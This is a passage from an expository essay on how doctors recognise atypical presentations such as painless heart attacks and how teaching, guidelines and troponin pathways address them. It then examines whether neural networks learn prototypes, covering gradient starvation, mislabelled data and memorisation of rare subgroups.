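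According to prototype theory, a doctor remembers a summary, or prototype, of how each disease usually looks and compares new patients with it. Bordage used Rosch's methods to look for prototypes among 100 medical students and 77 general practitioners. The categories were 14 broad groups of illness, such as respiratory or endocrine disorders. The students listed 285 features for six respiratory disorders. Only two of the features applied to all six disorders, and 235 applied to just one. Both students and doctors also rated some disorders as better examples of their group than others (pneumonia is a more typical respiratory disorder than sinusitis). In a true-or-false test, students wrongly rejected 2% of the true statements about typical disorders and 27% of those about less typical ones, while doctors wrongly rejected 3% and 18%. Only seven students and seven doctors took each version of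 the test.

Bordage published this work with Rose Zacks in 1984. It supports the idea that medical memory uses prototypes, but these prototypes are typical diseases within a group, not typical cases of one disease. For example, we can know that sinusitis is an atypical respiratory disorder without knowing how a doctor would interpret an atypical case of sinusitis.

According to exemplar theory, doctors remember individual patients and diagnose new ones by their resemblance to them. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) tested this on residents and general practitioners diagnosing skin disorders. Seeing one case of a disorder helped the doctors more with later cases of the same disorder that looked similar than with those that looked different. The answer choices always included the right diagnosis, so the doctors had not simply failed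 to think of its name. The effect persisted when the test came two weeks after the first case.

If doctors work this way, seeing a patient with a painless heart attack prepares them for others like her, while seeing forty patients with crushing chest pain helps very little.

Illness-script theory adds the patient's circumstances. A script has three parts: the *enabling conditions* that make a disease more likely, the *fault* in the body, and the *consequences*, which are the symptoms and signs. For a heart attack, these might be old age and smoking, a blocked coronary artery, and chest pain with sweating. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes a doctor who sees a young woman clutching the left side of her head and immediately thinks of migraine. A script allows for variation, so an atypical patient can still fit it, but the doctor has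 to work harder to match the two and is less sure of the result.

Custers and colleagues measured how much less sure students and doctors are of a diagnosis when the patient is atypical. They gave 30 final-year students and 30 family doctors, who averaged about 12 years in practice, short descriptions of patients with 16 diseases. Before each description the experimenter named a disease, and afterwards the participant estimated the probability that the patient had it. The descriptions for each disease came in four versions, one for each combination of typical or atypical background and typical or atypical symptoms.

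| Background | Symptoms | Students' mean estimate | Family doctors' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 73% | 80% |
| Atypical | Typical | 62% | 60% |
| Typical | Atypical | 53% | 57% |
| Atypical | Atypical | 41% | 41% |

The doctors were more confident than the students about the textbook patient, but no more confident about the patient who was unusual in every way. They also gave more weight to the patient's background. When an unlikely patient had typical symptoms, the doctors' estimate fell by 20 points and the students' by 11. This may partly explain why clinicians were less likely to see heart disease in younger women with chest pain.

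Unusual features are often weaker evidence for a disease, so a lower estimate is not in itself a mistake. The experiment was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic, where nobody names the right disease in advance.

All three theories can be partly true. Schmidt and Boshuizen, in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, describe them almost as stages. Students first learn how diseases work, then experience with patients turns that knowledge into scripts, and experts also draw on memories of particular patients. One result that doesn't fit comes from Boshuizen (1985), where students and a few doctors recalled typical case descriptions no better than atypical ones. But all three theories imply that a doctor who has met few atypical patients will have trouble recognising the next one. Where doctors train therefore matters, and *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* notes that the local population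 and its illnesses influence which scripts a clinician has available.

The theories suggest different ways to teach. A teacher who believes in prototypes would improve the summary of a disease, perhaps by stressing the features that separate it from diseases it could be mistaken for. One who believes in exemplars would show students many patients whose cases look different. A script theorist would spend more time on who gets the disease.

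### Does training help with the unusual cases?

No teacher can show students every form of a disease. *Evidence of the preferential use of disease prototypes over case exemplars* (Papa and Li, 2015) gives the example of a disease with ten characteristic signs. There is only one way to have all ten signs, but there are ten ways to have nine, 45 ways to have eight and 120 ways to have seven. In total, 638 combinations include at least five of the signs.

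Papa and Li trained 117 first-year students to tell apart nine causes of acute chest pain, using summaries of the diseases and individual cases. The students took the same test of 27 written cases before and after the training. Their scores rose by 1.32 standard deviations, a large gain, although some of it may have come from having already seen the cases. But both times, they did best on the most typical cases and worst on the least typical.

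Papa and Li took this pattern as evidence for prototypes. They argued that beginners have seen hardly any patients, so typicality should make little difference to them if they rely on remembered cases. This assumes a version of exemplar theory in which a doctor looks for the single remembered case that matches best. If doctors instead add up a new patient's resemblance to all the cases they remember, exemplar theory also predicts an advantage for typical patients, because they resemble more of those cases. Whichever theory is right, training can raise average performance a good deal and still leave doctors performing worst on atypical cases.

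Examiners may not realize how hard atypical cases are. *Automated Item Generation* studied medical exam questions written in four variants. The variants that differed more from the classic description of a disease were harder for students, which the people who set the pass mark did not seem to have expected.

### Mixing the diseases up

Teachers usually take one disease at a time and start with typical examples, but on a ward students have to work backwards from a complaint that several diseases could cause. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2003), Hatala, Brooks and Norman thought that students might learn more from practising on a mixture of diseases, which would make them notice the features that tell the diseases apart.

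A 1993 experiment by Klayman and Brown had already given the idea some support. People learned to diagnose two invented diseases, and those who learned the two together, with mixed examples, were better at telling new cases apart than those who learned one and then the other. But the participants had only two diseases to learn and hundreds of examples, and Hatala and colleagues point out that the experimenters had chosen features that favoured the mixed method.

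Hatala and colleagues studied the same question using electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to look for heart attacks. They gave 66 first-year medical students the same two-hour lesson and the same 12 practice tracings. Half practised each diagnosis in a block, straight after learning about it. The other half learned all the diagnoses first, then practised on a mixture and were encouraged to compare them. On an immediate test of six new tracings, the mixed group scored 47% and the blocked group 30%, a difference of about one tracing.

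That would be a remarkably large gain from reordering the same material, but each method was used in only one session and the students were not strictly randomised, so another difference between the sessions could have contributed. The same paper reports an experiment in which reorganising the lesson itself around features of the tracing instead of diagnoses made no significant difference (68% against 63%).

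The result did not hold up well in a later study by some of the same researchers. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017) enrolled 80 first-year students, again at McMaster University, in a longer course with 18 diagnoses plus the normal tracing. On tests straight after each part of the course, average scores for mixed and blocked practice differed by one percentage point. On a test of 20 new tracings some weeks later, students who had practised in blocks scored 34%, against 24% for those who had mixed practice.

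This study has its own problems, since only 51 students took the final test and some had switched groups to suit their timetables. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that mixing may help only after students have mastered the basics. That is plausible, because these students had seen two or three examples of each diagnosis and remembered little of the course. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* treats mixed practice as a requirement for comparing look-alike diseases. In a sense it must be, because students can't compare two diseases without seeing both, but it is less clear whether beginners should start that way.

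The gain that lasted in the 2017 study came from spreading the lessons over three weeks instead of giving them in one session. Students taught this way scored ten percentage points higher on both the immediate tests (52% against 42%) and the delayed one (34% against 24%). Spacing helps with learning in general, but it has no special connection with atypical patients. Neither ECG study reported separate scores for typical and atypical tracings, so a method could have raised the average in either study without helping students read the atypical ones.

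### Warnings and checklists

Another approach is to warn doctors about biases in their thinking, such as settling on the first diagnosis that fits. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), a research review by the psychologist Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them to reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits.

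This makes sense if the main problem is that doctors never think of the right disease. A doctor who knows about premature conclusions may still carefully consider gastritis, food poisoning and gallstones in a nauseous patient and never think of a heart problem.

A checklist of the dangerous causes of nausea would at least remind the doctor to consider a heart attack. The skin experiments suggest that this is only a partial remedy, because cases that looked unlike the earlier example were still harder even though the doctors always had the right answer on the list. Asking doctors to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing did not change the effect.

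These teaching experiments measured answers about written cases, skin disorders and tracings rather than what happened to patients. Formal standards have had the same weakness. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) found that most recommendations on training and testing doctors to read ECGs were based on consensus rather than clinical trials that included patient outcomes.

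### What the textbooks show

Teaching materials can leave out subgroups of patients, and people with dark skin are a clear example. Inflamed skin that looks red on a pale patient may look purple, brown or grey on a dark-skinned one, so a student who learns "red rash" from pictures of pale skin learns a feature that many patients don't show. The rash on a dark-skinned patient is atypical only compared with those pictures, and it is the usual presentation in a country where most people have dark skin.

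*Representations of Race and Skin Tone in Medical Textbook Imagery* (Louie and Wilkes, 2018) classified 4,146 images in four widely used textbooks of anatomy and physical examination. It found light skin in 74.5% of them, medium skin in 21% and dark skin in 4.5%. The racial mix in the books was fairly close to that of the American population, with about 20% of the images showing Black people. A publisher who checked only the racial balance could therefore have missed the shortage of dark skin.

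In 2020 Malone Mukwende, then a medical student in London, and two of his lecturers published *Mind the Gap*, a handbook of clinical signs on black and brown skin. Exemplar theory gives good reason to expect pictures of these signs to help, since doctors in the skin experiments did better on cases that resembled one they had seen. But counting pictures, even if the count improves from edition to edition, only measures what students could have looked at. Researchers would have to test students on dark-skinned patients to show that they diagnose those patients better.

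Teaching about old age has relied more on lists. Geriatrics students learn that a heart attack or an infection in an old person may appear as confusion, a fall or a loss of appetite. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* similarly advises doctors to ask systematically about symptoms besides chest pain, particularly in women, older people and people with diabetes. It adds that most of these patients do have chest pain or discomfort.

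That reminder is important, because a lesson about exceptions can easily leave students thinking the exceptions are typical. Lists have another limit. Confusion in an old person has so many possible causes that knowing the list seldom points to a diagnosis, though it can give the doctor a reason to order an ECG.

### Changing the words

In 2021 the American heart associations told doctors to stop using the word "atypical" for chest pain. The *2021 Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) recommends "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" or "noncardiac" instead, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021) uses the slogan "Noncardiac is in. Atypical is out." The guideline rejects "atypical" because the word does not help to find the cause and because people can take it to mean that the pain is harmless.

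Critics are right to object to the older term "atypical chest pain." The term describes how closely a patient's symptoms match the usual picture of heart pain, but the doctor needs to judge how likely the heart is to be the cause. A patient whose symptoms match poorly can still be in serious danger. The newer term, "possibly cardiac," reminds the doctor of that danger and suggests a next step.

The new words do not prevent the original error, however. A doctor who wrongly thinks that a woman's burning pain comes from her stomach can now write "noncardiac", which sounds more final than "atypical". The guideline gives this recommendation its strongest class but grades the evidence as limited data. The change is sensible, but the profession adopted it without showing that it leads to fewer missed heart attacks.

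Gulati and colleagues also widened the meaning of "chest pain" to include discomfort in the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen or jaw, as well as breathlessness and fatigue. This may do more than the ban on a word, because the same advice now covers patients with no pain in the chest. It also makes the term rather confusing, since it now includes patients who have no pain at all.

The 2026 definition, a joint statement by European, American and world heart organisations, discourages the terms "typical" and "atypical" because studies have found symptoms labelled atypical to be more common among women evaluated for heart attacks, and because the label may contribute to late diagnosis. The finding about women depends on who labels the symptoms and how. In the Edinburgh interviews, women with heart attacks had typical pain more often than men did. This inconsistency is perhaps a better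 reason to drop the label than the claim that it fits women.

### Changing what counts as a heart attack

The definition of a heart attack now relies less on symptoms. In 1979 a World Health Organization task force based the diagnosis on symptoms, the ECG and enzymes in the blood. For a living patient, the 2026 definition requires evidence of recent damage to the heart muscle, shown by a rise or fall in *troponin*, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. It also requires some sign that poor blood supply caused the damage. Symptoms can provide that sign, but so can an ECG or a scan, so a patient with no chest pain can meet the definition.

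The definition of a heart attack affects how atypical cases are counted as well as how they are treated. If it required chest pain, no painless case would count as a heart attack. But the diagnosis now depends in a similar way on a blood test for troponin. The 2026 definition acknowledges that there is no gold standard for diagnosing heart attacks that is independent of troponin, so nobody can fully check the test's accuracy.

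The threshold for a raised troponin is the level that 99% of healthy people fall below. Women's levels are lower than men's, and with the newest version of one test the women's threshold is half the men's. A single threshold is therefore too high for women, and the 2026 definition requires separate ones. The ECG criteria also differ by sex, and in two of the leads the tracing has to rise by 1.5 millimetres in a woman but by 2 or 2.5 in a man, depending on his age.

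In the Edinburgh study, a sensitive test with separate thresholds picked up many women whom the older test would have missed. But more diagnoses don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. The World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026) presents the new criteria as helping women, but the definition only appeared in August 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect on patients.

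### Testing instead of recognising

A hospital can require an immediate ECG for everyone over a certain age who arrives breathless. The nurse then needs to know only the patient's age and complaint, and the patient gets the test whether or not anyone has considered a heart problem.

Someone still has to read the ECG, and that also takes recognition. *EYE-ECG* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 78 studies with 10,056 participants, in which medical students read ECGs correctly 42% of the time and cardiologists 75%. Heart attacks can also look atypical on an ECG. When the classic pattern is missing, doctors treat the patient as having the less urgent kind of heart attack, but according to the 2026 definition, up to a quarter of these patients have a completely blocked artery.

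Troponin testing depends less on visual interpretation, because the laboratory reports a number, but it can miss heart attacks soon after symptoms begin. At the standard threshold, a test on arrival detects about 90% of heart attacks overall, but as few as 70% among people who come within three hours of their first symptoms. Hospitals therefore repeat the test after an hour or more and look for a change. They can also rule out a heart attack in many patients with a single sample by using a much lower threshold.

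A *decision pathway* is a fixed procedure for using these results to decide whom to send home, watch or treat. One example, the HEART Pathway, uses the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and two troponin tests. In a randomised trial summarised by Gulati and colleagues, doctors using it sent 40% of patients home early, compared with 18% under usual care. Fewer patients had further heart tests within 30 days (57% against 69%), and the average stay was 9.9 hours rather than 21.9.

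European guidelines recommend a faster pathway based on sensitive troponin tests an hour or two apart. According to figures in the American guideline, for every 1,000 patients tested, the pathway would rule out a heart attack in about 620, keep 250 under observation and flag 130 as probable heart attacks. Of the 620, about one would die or have another serious heart problem within 30 days.

These results come from real patients, unlike those of the teaching experiments. They show that hospitals can send many people home quickly and safely. The trials were not set up to measure whether the pathways find heart attacks that doctors would otherwise overlook. All the pathways in the American guideline are for patients with a suspected heart problem, so an old man with nausea never enters one if everyone believes he has food poisoning. Two of the pathways also require more than five minutes of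 chest pain or an equivalent symptom.

The HEART score also relies partly on recognition. Each of its five items gets 0, 1 or 2 points, and the points for history depend on how suspicious the patient's story sounds to the doctor. Take a 50-year-old with diabetes, a normal ECG and a normal first troponin. Age and diabetes give one point each. If the story sounds highly suspicious, the total is 4 and the patient counts as intermediate risk. If it sounds only slightly suspicious, the total is 2, and the patient can go home once the second troponin is normal too. The troponin tests protect a patient with an atypical story, but the score lowers her estimated risk because of that story.

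Testing more people, including those nobody suspects, is the obvious answer but has drawbacks. According to the 2026 definition, raised troponin is common in patients tested without a clear reason, because kidney disease, sepsis and stroke can all cause it. Follow-up tests cost money and can lead to more tests. The American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) warns about the cost of such layered testing and advises clinicians to choose the one test most likely to answer the question.

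False alarms are most frequent among the old, who are also most likely to have a heart attack without chest pain. About one in three patients over 75 with a possible heart attack has raised troponin, compared with one in 20 of those under 50, and no manufacturer has sought approval for thresholds adjusted for age. Suppose a hospital tested 1,000 people over 75 with nausea or breathlessness, and 20 of them were having heart attacks. If a third of the 1,000 had raised troponin, staff would have more than 300 other patients to investigate, even if the test caught all 20 heart attacks.

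## Do neural networks learn prototypes, and why might unusual members suffer?

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and changes the weights a little each time to reduce the error. The examples aren't labelled as typical or unusual, yet the trained network responds more strongly to some members of a class than to others, and it makes more mistakes on the unusual ones. This may be partly because the network stores an average heart attack and misses patients who are far from it. But large networks also memorise individual exceptions, and some causes of error on unusual cases have nothing to do with prototypes.

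### How typicality arises in training

Saxe and colleagues worked out mathematically how a very simple network learns. Their *deep linear network* applies two sets of weights in sequence, using only multiplication and addition. Given the identity of an item, such as a canary or a salmon, it learns to predict the item's properties, such as "can fly" or "can swim". After each attempt, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real properties.

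What the network learns depends on a table of how strongly each item goes with each property. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, rewrites this table as a sum of patterns:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A pattern usually corresponds to a distinction among the items, such as animals versus plants. The list v gives each item a position on that distinction, with animals positive and plants negative. The list u gives each property a weight, so moving, for example, counts towards being an animal. The number s is the strength of the distinction, or how much of the table it accounts for. In a table of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish.

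The network learns strong distinctions first. Starting from small random weights, it takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn a distinction of strength s, where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the tiny starting value. A distinction twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long. A network with only one set of weights learns all the distinctions at about the same time, so depth causes this order.

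This order can cause temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly goes up and later comes down. It goes up because the network has grouped the salmon with the canary as an animal but has not yet learned how fish differ from birds. Saxe and colleagues explain that the quickest way to reduce total error sometimes increases the error on a particular item for a while.

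In this theory, an item's typicality is its position v on a distinction. The most typical birds are at one end of the bird–fish scale and the most typical fish are at the other, with a rose near the middle. The position is a weighted count of the item's features:

typicality of item i = (1/Ps) Σ_m u_m · (feature m of item i)

where P is the number of training examples. Suppose that feathers and flying each have a weight of +1 and swimming has a weight of −1. Leaving out the scaling factor, a sparrow scores 2 and a penguin scores 0, no more than the rose. The network's response along the bird–fish distinction is proportional to this score, so it is weaker for unusual birds.

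The list of weights u also works as a prototype, because it is an average of all the items' features, weighted by how typical each item is. But the most typical bird on this scale is the one least like a fish, which may not be the one closest to the average bird.

The theory predicts that the network will learn about penguins late, but that with enough units and training it will also learn the weaker distinctions and end up with the right properties for every item. The network only handles items from its training set, whereas a diagnostic model has to handle new patients.

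When the data are noisy, the network may never learn a small group at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features in total. The network learns the category only if its *coherence* is greater than 1, where

coherence = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

Here p is the chance that a member of the category has one of the shared features, and q is the chance that an item outside the category has it. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and the term in square brackets equals 1. If 40 items share 40 features, their coherence is 1.26 and the network can learn the category. If they share only 30 features, coherence falls to 0.95 and the network does not learn it.

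So a network can still learn a small subgroup if its members have a lot in common. This may not help patients with an unusual form of a disease, because people who lack the usual symptoms can also differ a good deal from one another.

### Do people and networks agree on what is typical?

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, compared people's typicality ratings with scores from three image networks. Thirty people rated how well photographs fitted their categories, with 16 photographs for each of eight categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots. The networks had learned to sort 1.2 million images into 1,000 classes. The typicality score for each photograph was the strength of the network's response to the right class.

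The networks' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the people's ratings, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. An older system based on hand-designed image features scored 0.28. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.92, so the networks captured much of human typicality without being trained to. The results varied widely by category. The correlation was at least 0.73 for bananas, but between 0.07 and 0.38 for teapots.

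People and networks sometimes disagree about which examples are typical. People preferred a yellow banana without spots, which is closer to an ideal than to the bananas most of us eat, while one network rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. People also found bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows. The network rated them the other way round, perhaps because its training images contained few bed pillows. A network's typicality ratings can therefore depend on which images the data set's builders happened to collect.

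Language models have given weaker results, though researchers usually measure them differently. An early test, described in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024), used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Its results had a mean correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings across 16 categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from Rosch's work and another classic study. When they grouped the items by the models' internal representations, the groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

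The match within categories was much poorer. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's representations of words such as "robin" were to its representations of their categories, such as "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The internal layers that separated the categories best reproduced typicality less well than the input layer did.

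Shani and colleagues' conclusion that language models lose the fine structure of human concepts seems too strong. The distance between two words is a crude measure of typicality, particularly at the input layer, where the model has not yet processed anything. A model could score badly on this measure and still answer sensibly when asked which bird is more typical. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so the study left out the leading closed models.

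*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), an Italian study, used the models' predictions instead. For each category, it took the examples people thought of most and least readily, wrote a sentence saying that each belonged to the category, and checked which sentence a model gave the higher probability. The models had more trouble where people's examples differed less in how readily they came to mind, as we would expect if the models had learned some of the human structure.

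Like Bordage's work on typical diseases, these language studies compare different kinds of thing, not different cases of the same kind. A model could rank birds by typicality as people do and still have trouble with a painless heart attack.

### Typicality without a prototype

A system can rate some members of a category as more typical than others without storing a prototype, as exemplar theory proposes for doctors. Suppose a program has stored 100 heart attack cases, 90 with chest pain and 10 with only nausea and breathlessness, and scores each new patient by counting the stored cases that closely resemble hers. A patient with chest pain scores 90, and one with only nausea and breathlessness scores 10. The second patient is less typical by this score, even though the program never calculated an average case.

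The program may still diagnose her correctly despite her low typicality score. If only three stored patients without heart attacks resemble her, "heart attack" wins by ten to three.

A network's last layer usually works differently again. It has a list of weights for each class, and a class's score rises as the representation of a case moves in the direction of those weights. Lake and colleagues point out that we can read this list as a prototype. We can equally read it as one side of a boundary between classes, where the highest scores go to extreme cases rather than average ones.

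In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) tested which account best predicts what people find typical. They fitted three models to the representations of each of five image networks, including two (CLIP and SLIP) that had learned from pictures together with their captions. The models were a prototype model, an exemplar model that compares a picture with the individual training pictures, and a boundary model. They used the resulting 15 combinations to predict which of five pictures people would choose as the most and least typical of a category.

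Guessing would get both choices right 5% of the time. The best combination, a prototype model on top of an ordinary image classifier, reached 15.3%, but it was not consistently better than the others. Because people disagree with each other, the highest score a model could be expected to reach was about 33%. Inbar and Golan showed by simulation that the 15 combinations made different predictions, so a larger experiment might distinguish them. The boundary models were clearly better than the other two kinds at classifying pictures, so the model that best matches people's judgements of typicality need not be the best at recognising things.

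### Small groups and strong features

A small subgroup contributes little to the average error. If 1% of cases are atypical and the model misses half of them, halving that error rate would lower the overall error by only 0.25 percentage points. Lowering the error on all other cases by 0.3 points would reduce the average error more, even if the model did no better on the atypical ones.

This matters when a model cannot do well on both groups, for instance because it is too small. Large networks can mostly fit both during training. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that they typically get 95 to 100% of their training examples right, even when their accuracy on new examples is between 50 and 80%. Such a network has learned the right label for nearly every atypical case in its training data, but it still makes errors on new ones, because the few it has seen are a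 poor guide to the rest of the subgroup.

Strong features can also slow the learning of weaker ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) traces this to the usual loss function for classification, *cross-entropy*. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the loss for an example to which the network gives the score ŷ is

loss = log(1 + e^(−yŷ))

During training, an example pulls on its own score with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(yŷ)). This strength is 0.5 when the score is 0, meaning the network is undecided, and about 0.007 when the score reaches 5 on the correct side. The network therefore learns very little more from examples it already gets right with confidence.

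Suppose a training set contains 1,000 patients with heart attacks. All of them have the same faint change in their ECG, and 950 also have chest pain. The network learns about chest pain first because it is easy to pick up. It then gives those 950 patients high heart attack scores, and they almost stop influencing the weights, although their ECGs could have helped it learn the faint change. It has to learn that change mostly from the 50 patients without chest pain, who need the network to recognize it.

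*Gradient Starvation* says that one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the fully trained network's response to the second. In symbols, dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂ is the network's response to the second. It proves that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers only two classes and two features, in networks so wide that they behave almost linearly.

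The paper illustrates the effect with a small experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When a straight line could not separate them, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to fit narrowly between the groups, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard remedies against overfitting did not change this.

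Starvation can be useful too. If the weaker features are only noise, a network that ignores them will do better on new cases. Starvation does harm when a feature that looks unnecessary in the training data is the only one that some patients have.

### Bad labels and missing information

Labels may be less reliable for atypical cases. Feldman observes in general terms, without giving a count, that the mislabelled examples in most benchmark data sets are relatively atypical. There is reason to expect the same in medicine, because doctors miss atypical heart attacks more often than typical ones, and the record then contains the wrong diagnosis.

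Wrong labels can teach a model to repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose 60% of patients with an unusual set of symptoms are having heart attacks, but doctors miss a third of them. Then only 40% of the group will have a heart attack label in the training data. A model that learns these data perfectly and chooses the likelier label will send all of these patients home. If the test set has the same errors, the model's score will look better than it should.

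Some atypical cases also provide less information. If a record shows only that a 70-year-old woman feels sick, and one in 50 such patients is having a heart attack, no method can tell from the record whether she is having one. The best a model can do is give a probability of 2%.

More training examples would help with a rare presentation but not here, where the model needs another measurement, such as a troponin test. Part of a performance gap may therefore remain however good the model is, which limits what we can conclude from the gap.

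### Why an accurate learner has to memorise

Neural networks fit even the odd and mislabelled examples in their training data. Feldman argued that this is necessary for high accuracy on many kinds of data, though textbooks had generally treated it as a fault.

Feldman starts by treating a class as a mixture of subgroups, like the heart attacks in the earlier formula. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. He assumes that the subgroups have a *long tail*, meaning that a few are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial part of the data. He also assumes that a learner can't do well on some subgroups until it has seen at least one member of each.

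In a training set of n examples from such a mixture, many subgroups will appear exactly once. Some of these single examples come from subgroups that make up about 1/n of all cases. Learning the label of such an example improves accuracy on the whole subgroup, so it lowers the overall error by an amount on the order of 1/n. Others come from subgroups so rare that another member will almost never appear, so learning their labels is useless.

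One example isn't enough to tell which kind of subgroup it belongs to. An unusual heart attack might be the only training example of a form that affects one patient in a thousand, or it might be a one-off. A model that ignores all such cases to avoid learning the one-offs also misses the useful ones. When the data has a long tail of rare subgroups, enough of these cases are useful that learning them all gives the best accuracy.

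Feldman calculated how much error a learner adds by failing to fit examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. The calculation used 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, with the second most common subgroup half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup. A subgroup that appears once has an expected frequency of about 0.47/n (where n is the number of examples), roughly five times that of the rarest subgroup. A learner that failed to fit these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, whose error rate with ten equally common classes is about 15%.

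The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If the only example of a subgroup has a label that is more likely right than wrong, the learner should memorise it, even though the label will sometimes be a mistake. When the subgroup has many other examples, they can show that the label is wrong, and memorising it may do harm.

A real task requires less memorising when its subgroups have more in common. In Feldman's basic model, seeing examples of one subgroup may reveal nothing about another. But painless heart attacks share much of their biology with painful ones, so a neural network given the right measurements could recognise some of them without having seen a painless case.

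Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) took the argument further in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They constructed tasks in which any nearly optimal learner must store almost everything about many of the examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. This includes details irrelevant to the label, because the learner can't tell from one example which details matter. They also assume that subgroups are independent, which they accept greatly simplifies real language and images.

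### Removing the exceptions

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real networks. They measured how far a network had memorised a training example by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on it, if trained without it)

A score near 1 means that the network classifies the example correctly only when that example is in its training data. A score near 0 means that the network could classify it correctly after training on the other examples alone.

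Measuring this directly would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated it. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

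On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang looked through the images and found that those with low scores were mostly typical, while those with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the memorised 32% from training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabelled. Memorisation mattered much less for the handwritten digits, which vary less and have many more examples per class.

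They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved a network's chance of correctly classifying one test image of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those images, the effect came from a single training image.

On CIFAR-100, the pairs covered 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some drop on these images was certain, because Feldman and Zhang had chosen them for their dependence on particular training images. But they also account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, which means the removed training images had helped almost exclusively with the test images they resembled.

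Part of this effect comes from how the data sets were assembled. The strongest pairs were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of them. A network that recognises a second photograph of the same bee hasn't learned much about unusual bees. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sources. A hospital data set could have the same problem if scans of one patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

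These results are hard to explain if a network stores only a prototype for each class. Removing one odd picture from thousands would barely change an average, so it should not determine whether the network recognises another odd picture. In this respect, the networks resemble the doctors in the skin experiments, who were better at diagnosing a disorder after seeing one case that looked similar.

The exceptions may also be hard to see from a network's final layer. Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze its earlier layers and retrained only the last one on random subsets of the data. Only 38 examples appeared memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the odd examples close to ordinary members of their class. Researchers who examine only the last layers could therefore find a tight cluster around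 a prototype and overlook the memorising that produced it.

A network that memorises exceptions can still fail on the next unusual patient. A memorised case helps with patients who resemble it, so a training set may contain hundreds of atypical heart attacks but none similar enough to help with a particular new one.

It also follows that methods which limit memorising will hurt small subgroups most. One is *differential privacy*, which prevents a model from depending much on any one person's data during training. In an experiment that Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. On handwritten digits, where there are fewer exceptions to learn, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98%. Hospitals have good reasons to protect their patients' data in this way, but doing so may reduce accuracy more for patients with unusual illnesses.

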